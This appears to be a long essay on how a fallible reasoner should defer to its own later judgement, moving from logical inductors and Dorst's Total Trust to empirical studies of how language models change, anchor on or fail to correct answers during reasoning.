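Garrabrant and colleagues design a reasoner, the logical inductor, that doesn't need to be omniscient. It assigns probabilities to sentences in a formal language and revises them every day, while a slow deductive process supplies it with theorems. Each probability is the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a reasonably fast program can generate makes unlimited profits from these prices at limited risk. This relaxes the ban on Dutch books to allow those that are too hard to find.

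Such a reasoner has a form of the martingale property. Take a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, and let f(n) be some day after day n. Then

P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n[P_f(n)(φ_n)],

where E_n is the inductor's expectation on day n, and ≈ means that the gap shrinks to zero as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues call this No Expected Net Update. It follows from a more general theorem, Expected Future Expectations, which covers any quantity between 0 and 1 as well as the truth of sentences. Roughly, if prices rose predictably, traders could keep buying before the rise and selling after it.

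The result requires that a fast program can write out the sequence of sentences, as it could with "the nth digit of π is a 7". The later day must also be reasonably easy to compute, and the formal theory must be able to describe computations, because otherwise the inductor could not assign probabilities to statements about its own future prices. The result does not guarantee anything about a single sentence on a particular day.

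A further theorem, Self-Trust, is closer to the conditional form of Reflection. In the rough version that Garrabrant and colleagues give,

E_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p.

Even if a logical inductor currently assigns a claim a low probability, it assigns the claim a probability of at least 95% conditional on later assigning it more than 95%.

The principle should not hold exactly for some sentences about their own later probability. Let φ be "on the later day, I will give this sentence a probability below 0.5". If the later probability turns out to be 0.5 or more, φ is false, so on that supposition the inductor should now give it a probability near 0. The theorem accommodates such sentences by replacing the sharp cut-off at p with a gradual one. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter statement of the same results, describes this as limited-precision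 access to the later beliefs.

So a thinker who isn't omniscient can obey something very close to Reflection. It is unclear how much this tells us about language models, because the deductive process gives the inductor only theorems, whereas a model's chain of thought can give the model its own mistakes. The guarantees also hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

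### Experts who doubt themselves

A fallible thinker should have some doubt about her own reliability, and this causes trouble for Reflection even when her opinions are good. In *Evidence*, Dorst illustrates this with a panel made up of you and Imani. One of you is the expert, the person whose credences match what the evidence supports. Imani is certain that she is the expert, and you have a credence of 0.5 that she is. Suppose the expert, whoever that is, has a credence of 0.5 that Imani is the expert. Reflection tells you to adopt 0.5. But Imani's own credence is 1, so the expert must be you, and your credence that it is Imani should be 0.

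Dorst calls an expert modest if she is not certain that her own credences are the expert ones, and proves that a person can satisfy Reflection only if they are certain the expert isn't modest. What modesty means for a later self depends on what counts as the expert opinion. If it is whatever credence the person will in fact have, a modest later self is unsure what her own credences are. If it is the credence that sound reasoning would support, she is unsure whether she has reasoned soundly. Both readings seem relevant to language models, because their stated confidence often differs from the probability they assign to their answers, and their reasoning is often wrong.

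One popular repair, New Reflection, is related to Elga's rule for gurus and tells you to adopt the credence the expert would have if she learned that she was the expert. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) show that this rule is too weak. They compare two modest experts on a yes-or-no question. In each case, your credence starts at 0.5, and you know how the expert's credence depends on the truth.

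| | Her credence in yes if the truth is yes | Her credence in yes if the truth is no | Your expectation of her credence | Should she bet for you? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Second expert | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | No |

The second expert always favours the wrong answer, so her bets lose. You still satisfy New Reflection with respect to her, because she would work out the truth if she learned that she was the expert. The martingale property also holds, since your credence equals the one you expect her to have. The martingale property fails for the first expert, even though that expert is closer to the truth than you are in either case. A small predictable drift therefore doesn't prove that deferring is a mistake.

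### Letting the later opinion decide

Dorst and colleagues propose that to defer to someone is to prefer, for any decision, that her credences settle it instead of yours. You keep your own goals and give her something like power of attorney. They prove that you have this preference exactly when you satisfy a condition they call Total Trust. For any quantity X and any threshold t,

E_you(X | E_expert(X) ≥ t) ≥ t.

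Supposing that the expert's estimate of a quantity X is at least t, your estimate should be at least t as well. If X is 1 when a claim is true and 0 when it is false, this becomes a rule about credences, one-sided like a logical inductor's self-trust. Dorst explains that thresholds work where exact values fail because learning that the expert's credence is at least 0.5 rules out only lower values. Learning that it is exactly 0.5 also rules out any higher values it might have had, which can be evidence against the claim, as in Imani's case.

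Dorst originally conjectured that a rule about claims, including claims conditional on other claims, would be enough. He and his colleagues later found a counterexample with three possibilities, to which you give credences of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. A bet pays 29 in the first, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third, so you expect to lose 0.26 on it. You trust the expert in the weaker sense on every claim, yet she would recommend the bet whichever of her possible opinions she held, so Total Trust has to cover all quantities.

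Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable in this sense if you always expect to score best on it by reporting your actual estimate. Expecting the expert to do better on just one such measure isn't enough. Dorst and colleagues give cases in which you expect her to do better on the Brier score (the squared distance between credence and truth) but still shouldn't let her decide everything. Their proof that Total Trust is equivalent to being willing to let the expert make your decisions also assumes a finite number of possibilities.

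This form of deference lets you discount an overconfident later self. Suppose we care only about bets on whether an answer is right, and we have a record of 100 answers. The later self gave 40 answers a credence of 0.9, and 38 were right; it gave another 40 a credence of 0.8, and 30 were right; and it gave the last 20 a credence of 0.1, and one was right. When you learn that its credence is 0.8, yours should be 0.75. But for any bet on the answer, you should still prefer its credences to a flat 0.69, the overall share of right answers, because 68 of the 80 answers it rated at 0.8 or more were right. You can do both because the trust is restricted to one question. Dorst and colleagues show that if you trust an expert on everything and she has no doubt that she is the expert, Total Trust reduces to Reflection.

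Total Trust can hold only if the later self's overconfidence is limited. If only 30 of the 40 answers in the top group had been right, the later self would pay 85 cents for bets worth 75. Total Trust then fails, and you shouldn't let the later self's credences settle every bet, though it might still be wise to let it choose the answer. For a language model, the best policy may well be to take the later answer and ignore its stated confidence.

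### A hundred questions

Suppose a model answers 100 questions at once and then again after a full chain of thought. These figures are invented:

| | Late answer right | Late answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early answer right | 57 | 3 |
| Early answer wrong | 23 | 17 |

Out of 100 questions, the early answers are right on 60 and the late answers on 80. Both are right on 57 and both are wrong on 17. On 10 of those 17, the model gives the same wrong answer twice, so the two answers agree on 57 + 10 = 67 questions and disagree on 33.

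When the early and late answers disagree, the late one is right in 23 of 33 cases (70%), the early one in 3 (9%), and neither in 7. When they agree, they are right in 57 of 67 cases (85%). A model given these rates, and no special information about the particular question, should give the late answer every time. Its credence in that answer should be 0.85 if the two answers agree and 0.70 if they disagree. Before the answers are compared, the martingale property requires its credence to be 0.80, the average of those two values weighted by how often each case arises.

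A credence of 0.70 in the late answer doesn't mean choosing it 70% of the time. The choice on the 33 disagreements affects the score like this:

| What the model does when its answers disagree | Questions right out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always keeps the early answer | 60 |
| Picks one of the two at random | 70 |
| Picks the late answer 70% of the time | 74 |
| Always takes the late answer | 80 |
| Takes the right answer whenever it has one | 83 |

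The last row shows the highest score possible from choosing between the two answers. To get closer to that score, the model needs information about the particular case. Suppose that in five of the disagreements the chain ran out of space before it finished, and that the early answer was right in three of these and the late answer in one. The model would score 82 if it kept its early answer in those five cases. So "always side with later reasoning" is the best rule only for a model that can't tell a good chain from a bad one.

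The model's confidence doesn't affect its score, but it does affect whether the model asks for a check. Suppose a wrong answer costs $10, and a person will check an answer for $2 and correct it if necessary. Without a check, the expected loss is about $3 when the answers disagree and about $1.50 when they agree, so only the disagreements are worth checking. Checking them costs $66 and prevents ten errors worth $100, which saves $34. A model that is 99% sure of all its late answers estimates the expected loss at 10 cents and never asks for a check, so it misses that saving even though it gets the same 80 questions right.

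### What a test has to measure

To test whether a model defers appropriately, we first need to know how often each answer is right when the two disagree. The overall accuracies show which answer is right more often in these cases, but not how often. Only the late answer is right on 23 questions and only the early answer on 3, and any model with totals of 80 and 60 must have the same difference of 20. But another model with those totals might be right both times on 40 questions, only early on 20 and only late on 40. It should also favor its late answers, but its early answers would be right in 33% of disagreements instead of 9%, and would deserve much more credence.

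How often the early and late answers share the same mistake also matters. In the original example, both answers were wrong in 17 cases. If they had given the same wrong answer in only 2 of those, matching answers would be right 97% of the time, and the late answer would be right in just 56% of the disagreements. A test therefore has to record which wrong answer the model gave each time.

The experiment must also measure how often the model picks each answer, and how often it picks neither. In an ordinary run, the answer at the end of the chain is the late answer, so a count would show complete deference regardless of the model's disposition. The experimenter therefore has to give the model a choice, for example by presenting both answers and asking for a final one. They also have to split the results by which answer was right, because a model that picks the late answer 90% of the time might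 be rejecting the few bad chains or rejecting good ones at random.

The last measurement is the model's confidence after it has chosen, taken separately for agreements and disagreements. In the example, these should be about 85% and 70%. A model that reports 80% throughout is right on average, but has not adjusted its confidence for the disagreement. The experiment also needs many disagreements, because with only 33, an observed rate of 70% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 53% to 83%.

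## How often does further reasoning change the first answer?

In the invented example of a hundred questions, the early and late answers disagreed on 33. In real experiments, the share that disagree ranges from almost none to more than nine in ten. It depends mainly on the task and on when the experimenter records the first answer, which can be before the model has reasoned at all or after it has worked out an answer.

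### After the first worked-out answer

Kang and colleagues count changes of answer only after a first candidate answer appears in the text of the chain. They ran eight reasoning models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems and collected 3,427 chains from each model. More than 90% of re-examinations confirmed the previous candidate, and corrections usually made up less than 2%. The text after the first candidate made up 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens and raised its accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

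The 2% figure understates the effect of re-examination because Kang and colleagues count every stretch of text between two candidate answers. A model that solves the rectangle problem correctly and then checks its answer six times adds six confirmations to the total.

Kang and colleagues trained a small detector to end Qwen3-8B's thinking at its first candidate answer. Letting the model finish reasoning instead reduced its errors by a fifth on average across five test sets. On Math500, the easiest set, the error rate fell from 5.6% to 2.6%, a reduction of about half. On AIME 2025, it fell from 35.0% to 29.2%, a reduction of about a sixth. These figures are rough because the detector sometimes stops the model in the wrong place. They are also the number of errors corrected minus the number introduced, since *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) shows that further reasoning can mislead a model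 that already has the right answer.

Kang and colleagues also tested what models learn from training on re-examination. They took reasoning chains that solved their problem and stated the right answer more than six times, then cut each one at its first candidate answer, its second, and so on up to its sixth. They trimmed the six resulting training sets to 28 million tokens each, so the set with the shortest chains covered 6,754 problems and the set with the longest covered 3,405. Two ordinary models, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 4.05 points higher on average after training on the longest chains than on the shortest. Better first candidates accounted for 3.75 of those points. Re-examination added only 0.3, although the models used 5,636 more tokens on it per problem.

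Models might rarely correct themselves because chains like these mostly repeat a right answer and so contain few corrections to imitate. To test this, Kang and colleagues took 6,000 problems that each had one chain with a correction and one with only confirmations, and varied the mixture used for training. The share of chains with a correction ranged from none to all, but the chance that the next attempt replaced a wrong candidate with a right one stayed between about 4% and 6%. Reinforcement learning, which here rewards right final answers, also mainly improved the first candidate. It raised first-candidate accuracy by 7.7 points in a 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in a 32-billion-parameter one, but increased the gain from re-examination by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

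However, a better first candidate may itself result from a correction. If a model writes "w² = 52" and fixes the mistake before it gives any area, Kang and colleagues would record only a right first answer. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) tests this kind of repair by cutting 193 reasoning chains at an intermediate equation, changing one digit in it and letting the model continue. Even among continuations with no phrase announcing a rewrite, the share that recovered rose from 7.8% before reinforcement learning to between 40% and 46% after it. So reinforcement learning can improve self-correction that happens before the first candidate, which a count starting from that candidate misses.

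### From the instant answer onwards

Datta and colleagues record the answer a model gives before any reasoning, then force another after each sentence of reasoning. Qwen3-4B changed its answer on 32% of questions overall and wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change. The results differed greatly between tasks.

| What Qwen3-4B has to produce | Questions where the answer ever changes | The same, ignoring brief flips | Changes per chain | The same, ignoring brief flips |
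|---|---|---|---|---|
| The name of a software tool to use | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| One of four options | 41.4% | 33.0% | 3.59 | 0.61 |
| A search query | 46.5% | 37.0% | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| A number | 80.6% | 76.5% | 7.15 | 1.64 |

The columns that ignore brief flips count a new answer only once it has held for several sentences, a procedure known as smoothing. On multiple-choice questions, Datta and colleagues record the most probable option at each cut, so a flip means that the latest sentence changed which option was ahead and is not just sampling noise. A sentence that tries out option D could briefly put D ahead even if the model has no lasting preference for it. Smoothing also makes the model appear to decide earlier. On AIME 2026, the text after the last change made up 16.4% of the reasoning in the raw sequences and 32.9% in the smoothed ones.

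*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that a forecasting model's forced answer matched its most common reasoned answer on 67% of test questions, but on only 56% of a set from early 2026. Reasoning mostly made the model more confident in the answer that was already ahead.

The two ways of counting measure different parts of the chain. Suppose a model would have guessed D for the rectangle without reasoning, but works out C and then checks C twice. Kang and colleagues would count two confirmations, while Datta and colleagues would count a correction. A low rate of change after the first candidate therefore doesn't show how much the earlier reasoning improved the answer. On some tasks, that reasoning accounts for most of the model's accuracy. When Datta and colleagues made Qwen3-4B answer with no reasoning, its accuracy fell by about 60 points on numerical questions and by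 15 on multiple-choice ones.

An answer that never changes can still be wrong. Datta and colleagues report that on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the model's accuracy was only 5.2%, but its forced answer stayed the same throughout its reasoning on 39.2% of questions. So on at least a third of the questions, the model had a wrong answer before it began to reason and never changed it.

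### How much text comes after the answer settles

Several studies measure how much of its reasoning a model writes after its answer has stopped changing. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, find that five models write 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after that point. In *Settle* (2026), 84% to 88% of chains on MATH-500 reached a correct answer, typically between a fifth and a third of the way through, that held at every later check. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, find that models often move to a stable answer in a single step.

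*Concise-9B* (Lorup, 2026) has the most detailed measurements. Lorup forced an answer from Qwen3.5-9B every 2,048 tokens. An answer counts as settled from the first point after which every forced answer matches the final one. On 1,276 hard problems, 54% of the thinking came after the answer settled, and on 2,275 more varied problems, 64% did. In chains that ended in a wrong answer, the figure was 59% on both sets, so a long stretch without a change is little evidence that the answer is right.

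Lorup also searched the same chains for explicit statements such as "the answer is". By that measure, only 5% to 11% of the tokens came after the answer had settled. If forced to answer, the model would have given its final answer long before it stated it as a conclusion. This is another reason why studies that read candidate answers from the text and studies that force the model to answer reach different conclusions about when it decides.

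The settling point can be identified only in hindsight, so the reasoning after it isn't necessarily wasted. Many answers hold steady for a while and then change for the better. When Lorup stopped each chain as soon as three forced answers in a row agreed, accuracy on the hard problems fell by 9.2 points, and with two in a row it fell by 13.7. Min and colleagues tested a similar rule with more frequent checks on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, and average accuracy over five benchmarks fell from 81.7% to 23.2%.

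This matters for deference because it isn't clear partway through a chain whether the model's current answer will last. More thinking can still be worthwhile even if most chains turn out to have needed less. On 213 of Lorup's hard problems, the model reached its 32,000-token limit before finishing. Extending those chains to 80,000 tokens produced a net gain of 32 correct answers.

### Beyond mathematics

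Most of these figures come from small open models working on mathematics or multiple-choice questions. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven larger or commercial models on 400 rebus puzzles, which encode a word or phrase in pictures and the arrangement of characters. It compared the first and last answers in each visible reasoning chain.

| Model | First answer right | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers lost | Final answer right |
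|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.1% | 5.9% | 0.0% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.5% | 11.9% | 0.0% | 15.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.6% | 6.5% | 5.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.2% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 42.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 52.5% | 11.8% | 5.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 50.0% | 22.8% | 5.9% | 58.4% |

All eleven models ended with more right answers than they started with, but even Qwen 3.8 Max corrected fewer than a quarter of its wrong first answers. The rows are hard to compare because the recorded reasoning averages 105 characters per puzzle for GPT-5.6 Sol and over 19,000 for Kimi K3. A chain of 105 characters is probably a summary or a fragment, in which case its "first" answer may follow a lot of reasoning that outsiders can't see. The two zeros for losses are also based on very few right first answers.

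Guo and colleagues then looked in the chains for better ideas that the model produced but didn't use. They scored each stage of a chain on its answer, the clues it used and whether the two fitted together. Depending on the model, 7.7% to 60.2% of the improvements were lost in later reasoning. In chains where the model explicitly noted a conflict between its answer and the clues, it failed to make a useful revision 33% to 67% of the time. The scoring takes some judgement, and two language models that labelled the same 50 chains agreed on whether a useful revision had occurred in 87% of them.

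A model can also revise its answer and repeat the mistake. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), models had to write test questions that followed certain rules, such as not copying existing questions. Models scored better on average when they tried again after re-examining their work, but attempts that followed a failure broke the rules in the same way 85% of the time. Reasoning models improved no more than other models.

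Whether reasoning training helps a model recover from a mistake seems to depend on the task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares how often reasoning models and ordinary models recover after a detected failure in their chain of reasoning. The reasoning models recovered two to three times as often on tasks that benefit from step-by-step computation, but less often on LogiQA2, a set of logic questions that the study classifies as pattern-matching.

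### Does a wrong start cause a wrong finish?

Low correction rates suggest that the start of a chain of reasoning largely determines how it ends. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) test this in three ways.

One study sampled 64 chains for each of 60 AIME questions and treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step. It forced an answer at that point and compared it with the answer at the end of the full chain. Excluding questions that a model always or never solved, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's final accuracy was 40% lower when its first-step answer was wrong.

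This is a correlation, and harder questions could produce it by making both answers wrong. Liao and colleagues partly control for difficulty by sorting questions into three bands, and the drop appears in each. But "wrong" here also covers first steps that contain no mistake and just haven't got far enough, as when a model correctly reaches "w² = 25", stops there and guesses D. Some of the drop may therefore occur only because chains that had made more progress were more likely to succeed.

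In the next test, Liao and colleagues took the written solution at the end of a successful chain, deleted the sentences that announced the answer, and put the rest at the beginning of a new chain, followed by "Alternatively". In a second version, they changed the result in the working by 1 or 10. The 7-billion-parameter model finished with the right answer 94.8% of the time with the correct working and 28.5% with the altered working. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%.

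Because the two versions differ only in that number, the number must have caused the difference in results. The experiment shows that a model often fails to overturn a nearly complete solution that contains a wrong result. It is weaker evidence about ordinary beginnings, which seldom contain a whole solution. It also compares a wrong start with a very helpful one, so measuring the harm done by the wrong start also requires testing the model with no inserted text.

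The third test provides this baseline. Liao and colleagues built a benchmark of 53 competition problems, each with a flawed first step that a 7-billion-parameter model had written and two smaller models had failed to recover from. Most of the eight models they tested scored 3.7 to 11.4 points lower (about two to six problems) when they had to continue from the flawed step than when they started from the question alone. The largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, did no worse. So a bad start causes some failures, but its effect is far smaller than the 40% in the correlation, even though Liao and colleagues had selected starts that were hard to recover from.

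Other experiments suggest that many chains go wrong later. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) samples 16 new continuations from each of ten evenly spaced points in failed Qwen3-4B chains on AIME 2026. In the examples shown, continuations from early points often succeed, but the success rate then drops sharply and stays low. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) finds that models which end with a wrong answer are rarely committed to it from the start. The reasoning model more often moved gradually towards its wrong answer than switched to it suddenly.

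These findings are compatible with Liao and colleagues' second test. A model can usually recover from a vague or unpromising opening, but it has much more difficulty once the text contains a worked-out wrong result. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models often still give the right final answer after experimenters insert errors in their reasoning.

### When the first guess conflicts with the reasoning

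A model's instant guess might influence its reasoning even if the model never writes the guess down. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, measured such guesses by making models answer each question 64 times without thinking. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1's most common guess was right for 3.3% of problems, and its reasoned answer was right for 76.7%. On a task of counting letters in a word, posed in Chinese, the figures were 55.8% and 99.2%. So these models abandon most of their wrong guesses when they reason.

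Models seem to reason for longer when their guesses are further from their reasoned answers. Dang and colleagues split the questions in half by the size of this gap. Chains in the half with the larger gap were at least 21% longer, and in one case 43% longer. Harder questions might explain this, since they could produce both worse guesses and longer chains. But the models needed about the same amount of text to reach their first worked-out answer whether the gap was large or small, and most of the extra length came afterwards, while they were checking.

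Dang and colleagues ran two interventions to establish the cause, both on a 14-billion-parameter model. In one, they deleted the question from the model's input as soon as it had worked out an answer. After that point, the model wrote 31% to 54% less than it otherwise did, depending on the task. Accuracy barely changed on letter counting and rose on AIME 2025 from 36.7% to 46.7%, a gain of three problems out of 30. This shows that access to the question prolongs the checking, but not that the guess is responsible, because a model without the question also has much less to check its answer against.

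The other intervention acts on the guess more directly. Dang and colleagues trained the model on 50 rewordings of a statement giving the answer to one letter-counting question, then asked it that question. As a control, they trained it on similar statements about other words.

| Original guesses | Statements used in training | Average length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the reasoned answer | Wrong, about other words | 355.5 | 89.5% |
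| Close to the reasoned answer | Wrong, about this word | 454.9 | 83.4% |
| Far from the reasoned answer | Right, about other words | 600.8 | 67.0% |
| Far from the reasoned answer | Right, about this word | 412.1 | 76.6% |

A planted wrong answer made the chains 28% longer, and a planted right one made them 31% shorter. This is good evidence that the answer a model is initially inclined to give affects how long it reasons, at least on this simple task. The effect on the final answer was smaller. After training on a wrong answer, the model still reasoned its way to the right one 83.4% of the time, 6.1 percentage points less often than the control. Training may have altered the reasoning as well as the initial guess, so the guess might not account for all of that difference.

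## Does a model hold on to an answer because it can see that it gave it?

To tell anchoring from mere persistence, an experimenter has to run the model both with and without its earlier answer in its context. Psychologists can't do this with people, because people remember what they chose. A language model has only the text that the experimenter passes on from an earlier exchange, so its answer is easy to hide.

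### Showing and hiding the answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models which of two latitudes belongs to a given city, then prompted them again for a final answer. In half of the conditions, the second prompt showed the model's first answer, and in the other half it showed "xx" instead. The second prompt also included advice attributed to another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The experimenters invented this adviser and made it agree with the model's first answer, disagree with it, or give no answer.

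Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was shown. GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when their first answers were shown.

A model may hold on to an answer it can see because it relies more on its prompt than on knowledge stored in its weights. In a follow-up, Kumaran and colleagues invented 400 cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the answer and the facts needed to check it were both in view. The gap remained, with answers changing in 33.2% of cases when the original answer was hidden and 17.2% when it was displayed.

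The cases without advice give the cleanest comparison, because the second prompt contains no new information about the city. When its answer was hidden, Gemma sometimes changed it because of random sampling and the prompt's different wording, but its average confidence in its first choice barely changed. When its answer was displayed, Gemma never changed it, and its confidence was 0.21 too high. This effect is anchoring and not just persistence, because the displayed answer came from the same weights and the same question and so gave Gemma no further evidence about the city.

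A model could also keep a displayed answer by copying it without rereading the question. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked which of two numbers was even, a task that the model always got right, and in some runs replaced its answer with the wrong one. Averaged over all kinds of advice, the model changed the displayed answer 74.5% of the time when that answer was wrong and 8.8% of the time when it was right. So the model does take the question into account, but it still kept about a quarter of the planted wrong answers.

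### Too much weight on disagreement

The same models gave in too easily when the adviser disagreed. Suppose a model is 80% sure of option B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks A. By Bayes's theorem, its credence in B should drop to

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63,

and it should keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have after opposing advice. In this example, that would take it to 0.37 and make it switch to A. After supporting advice, the ratio was only 1.10.

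An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question is no better than chance, so Gemma should have ignored its advice. But when Gemma's answer was hidden and its initial confidence was below about 0.77, it switched more than half the time. According to the prompt, the adviser had also been trained on exactly the same data as Gemma. If that makes the two models likely to share mistakes, even the Bayesian calculation gives the advice too much weight.

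The two biases can offset each other. When advice opposed its first answer, Gemma changed that answer in 85.0% of cases if it was hidden and 39.2% if it was displayed. Its final confidence in its first choice was 0.30 too low when the answer was hidden but only 0.09 too high when it was displayed. An experiment that always displayed the first answer and always contradicted it would therefore make the model seem to weigh advice fairly well.

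### Whose answer is it?

Kumaran and colleagues next told Gemma that the displayed answer came from a different language model of similar size, and the anchoring disappeared. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was displayed and 31.3% when it was hidden. They conclude that the model sticks to its own answer out of a drive for self-consistency. A sensible reader would instead give more weight to another model's answer, since it is at least some independent evidence, while one's own earlier answer to the same question is not.

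An experiment on worked answers points the other way. Ni (2026, *Position Matters More Than Channel*) asked Qwen3.5-27B, with its thinking mode off, to explain each answer in two to four sentences. The main results come from 100 four-option questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time. Ni recorded the model's first explanation and answer, then asked the question again. Some prompts replayed the recorded text as the model's own previous turn, while others quoted it as another participant's worked solution. After this text, Ni added a note saying that another participant had chosen a particular option.

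The note sometimes named a wrong option and sometimes the right one, so Ni could measure losses and corrections separately. Only some versions of the note included an argument for the option.

| Text before the note | Right answers lost after a bare wrong note | Right answers lost after a wrong note with an argument | Wrong answers corrected after a bare correct note | Wrong answers corrected after a correct note with an explanation |
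|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 40.2% | 80.2% | 95.0% |
| First explanation and answer, as the model's own turn | 1.9% | 20.5% | 23.3% | 71.4% |
| First explanation and answer, quoted from someone else | 1.0% | 16.1% | 44.8% | 80.0% |
| First answer only, as the model's own turn | 8.4% | 30.9% | 43.9% | 89.7% |

A replayed explanation protected right answers under either attribution. Ni detected no difference between the two, although the data can't rule out one of around five points. Neither filler text of the same length nor a worked solution for a different wrong option gave any detectable protection. When Ni planted the wrong solution in the model's own turn and left out the note, the model lost 18% of its right answers. So the model is responding mainly to what the earlier text argues for, as it did when Liao and colleagues started its reasoning with an altered solution.

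The replay also makes the model more likely to keep wrong answers. A bare note naming the right option corrected 80.2% of wrong answers when nothing came before it, but only 23.3% when it followed the model's own explanation. Part of this gap arises because the replay made the model less likely to correct itself even without advice. After allowing for that, the note's effect still fell by about 40 percentage points.

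Whether replaying the model's own explanation helps depends on how often the notes are correct. Suppose a model first gets 60 of 100 such questions right, and half of the bare notes are correct. Then 30 right answers are paired with a wrong note, and 20 wrong answers with a correct one. At Ni's rates, the replay would save about 8 right answers but prevent about 11 corrections. If only a quarter of the notes were correct, it would save about 12 right answers and prevent about 6 corrections.

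Whether the model gave the answer itself could still matter when the answer is wrong. A bare correct note fixed 44.8% of wrong answers when the explanation was quoted from someone else, nearly twice the rate when it appeared as the model's own turn. After Ni subtracted the corrections that happen without advice, the replay reduced the note's effect by 40 points in the model's own turn and 32 when quoted, but both estimates are too uncertain to establish a difference. Besides attribution, the two formats differ in structure, since one is a conversation with several turns and the other is a single message.

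These results come from one model with thinking turned off, and the answer key has problems. A second language model disagreed with 11.2% of the key's answers that it checked, and the protection was smaller on the questions where it agreed with the key.

Kumaran and colleagues' results may differ from Ni's because of what the models were shown. Gemma was shown a bare letter, which gives a reader no reason to accept it except its source. Qwen was shown an explanation, which can be persuasive whoever wrote it. Ni's data fit this to some extent. When a wrong note came with an argument, showing the first answer alone appeared to reduce losses from 40.2% to 30.9% if it was presented as the model's own turn, but losses were 40.3% if it was attributed to another participant. However, about a fifth of the replies ran out of space when the answer was attributed to another participant, so Ni draws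 no conclusion from that case.

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) also finds that seeing the reasoning behind an answer affects a model's judgment more than having given the answer does. Models judged their own answers immediately after giving them, and also acted as outside judges of answers with the reasoning either shown or hidden. Their pattern of approvals for their own answers was similar to the one with the reasoning shown and different from the one with it hidden.

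Changing only the stated author of an answer has a small effect on how models rate it. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) showed 40 model versions identical answers and said that either the model itself or another assistant had written them. The versions rated the answers 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when told the answers were their own. In a related test, 34 versions corrected every wrong answer under both labels. The label didn't stop them from correcting these easy mistakes, but the test couldn't show whether it would affect their correction of harder ones.

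If a drive for self-consistency explains anchoring, it should also affect answers to related questions. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, planted a "Yes" or "No" in the model's own turn after a question such as "Is chess a sport?" and then asked another question about chess. The planted word shifted the second answer in all 22 open models tested, but not in a consistent direction. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely in only 12% of question pairs when the model answered as a survey respondent, but in 81% when it answered as a helpful assistant. The questions and their logical relations were the same in both cases, so a simple drive for consistency can't explain both results.

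### Errors that a model corrects only in someone else's text

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, finds a much larger difference between how models treat their own text and how they treat other people's. In the simplest example, a question asking for 1 + 1 is followed by "The answer is 3." The model replies that the answer is 2 when this sentence is in the user's message, but when it is in the model's own turn, the model ends its reply there without correcting it.

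Tsui applied the same comparison to three sets of problems: 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with a planted error in the working, and 448 harder problems with errors that language models had really made. The measure, called the self-correction blind spot, is

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

If a model reaches the right answer in 80 of 100 cases when the error is in the user's message, and in 20 of 100 when it is in the model's own turn, its blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. The formula divides by 80 because a model that can't solve a problem will fail wherever the error appears. Only the problems it can solve when the error is in the user's message show whether it is failing to use an ability it has.

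The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Tsui also found blind spots of 52.5% in Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% in Claude Sonnet 4.

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B solved 4.5% of the problems when the error was in its own turn. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%, compared with 89.4% when thinking was on. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models could evidently correct these errors, and a word that usually introduces a correction was often enough to make them do so.

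Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five common collections of example replies used to train ordinary chat models, the median reply contains no such words. In two collections of text written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170. Polished replies rarely include a mistake followed by its correction, so a model trained on them has had little chance to learn to correct itself.

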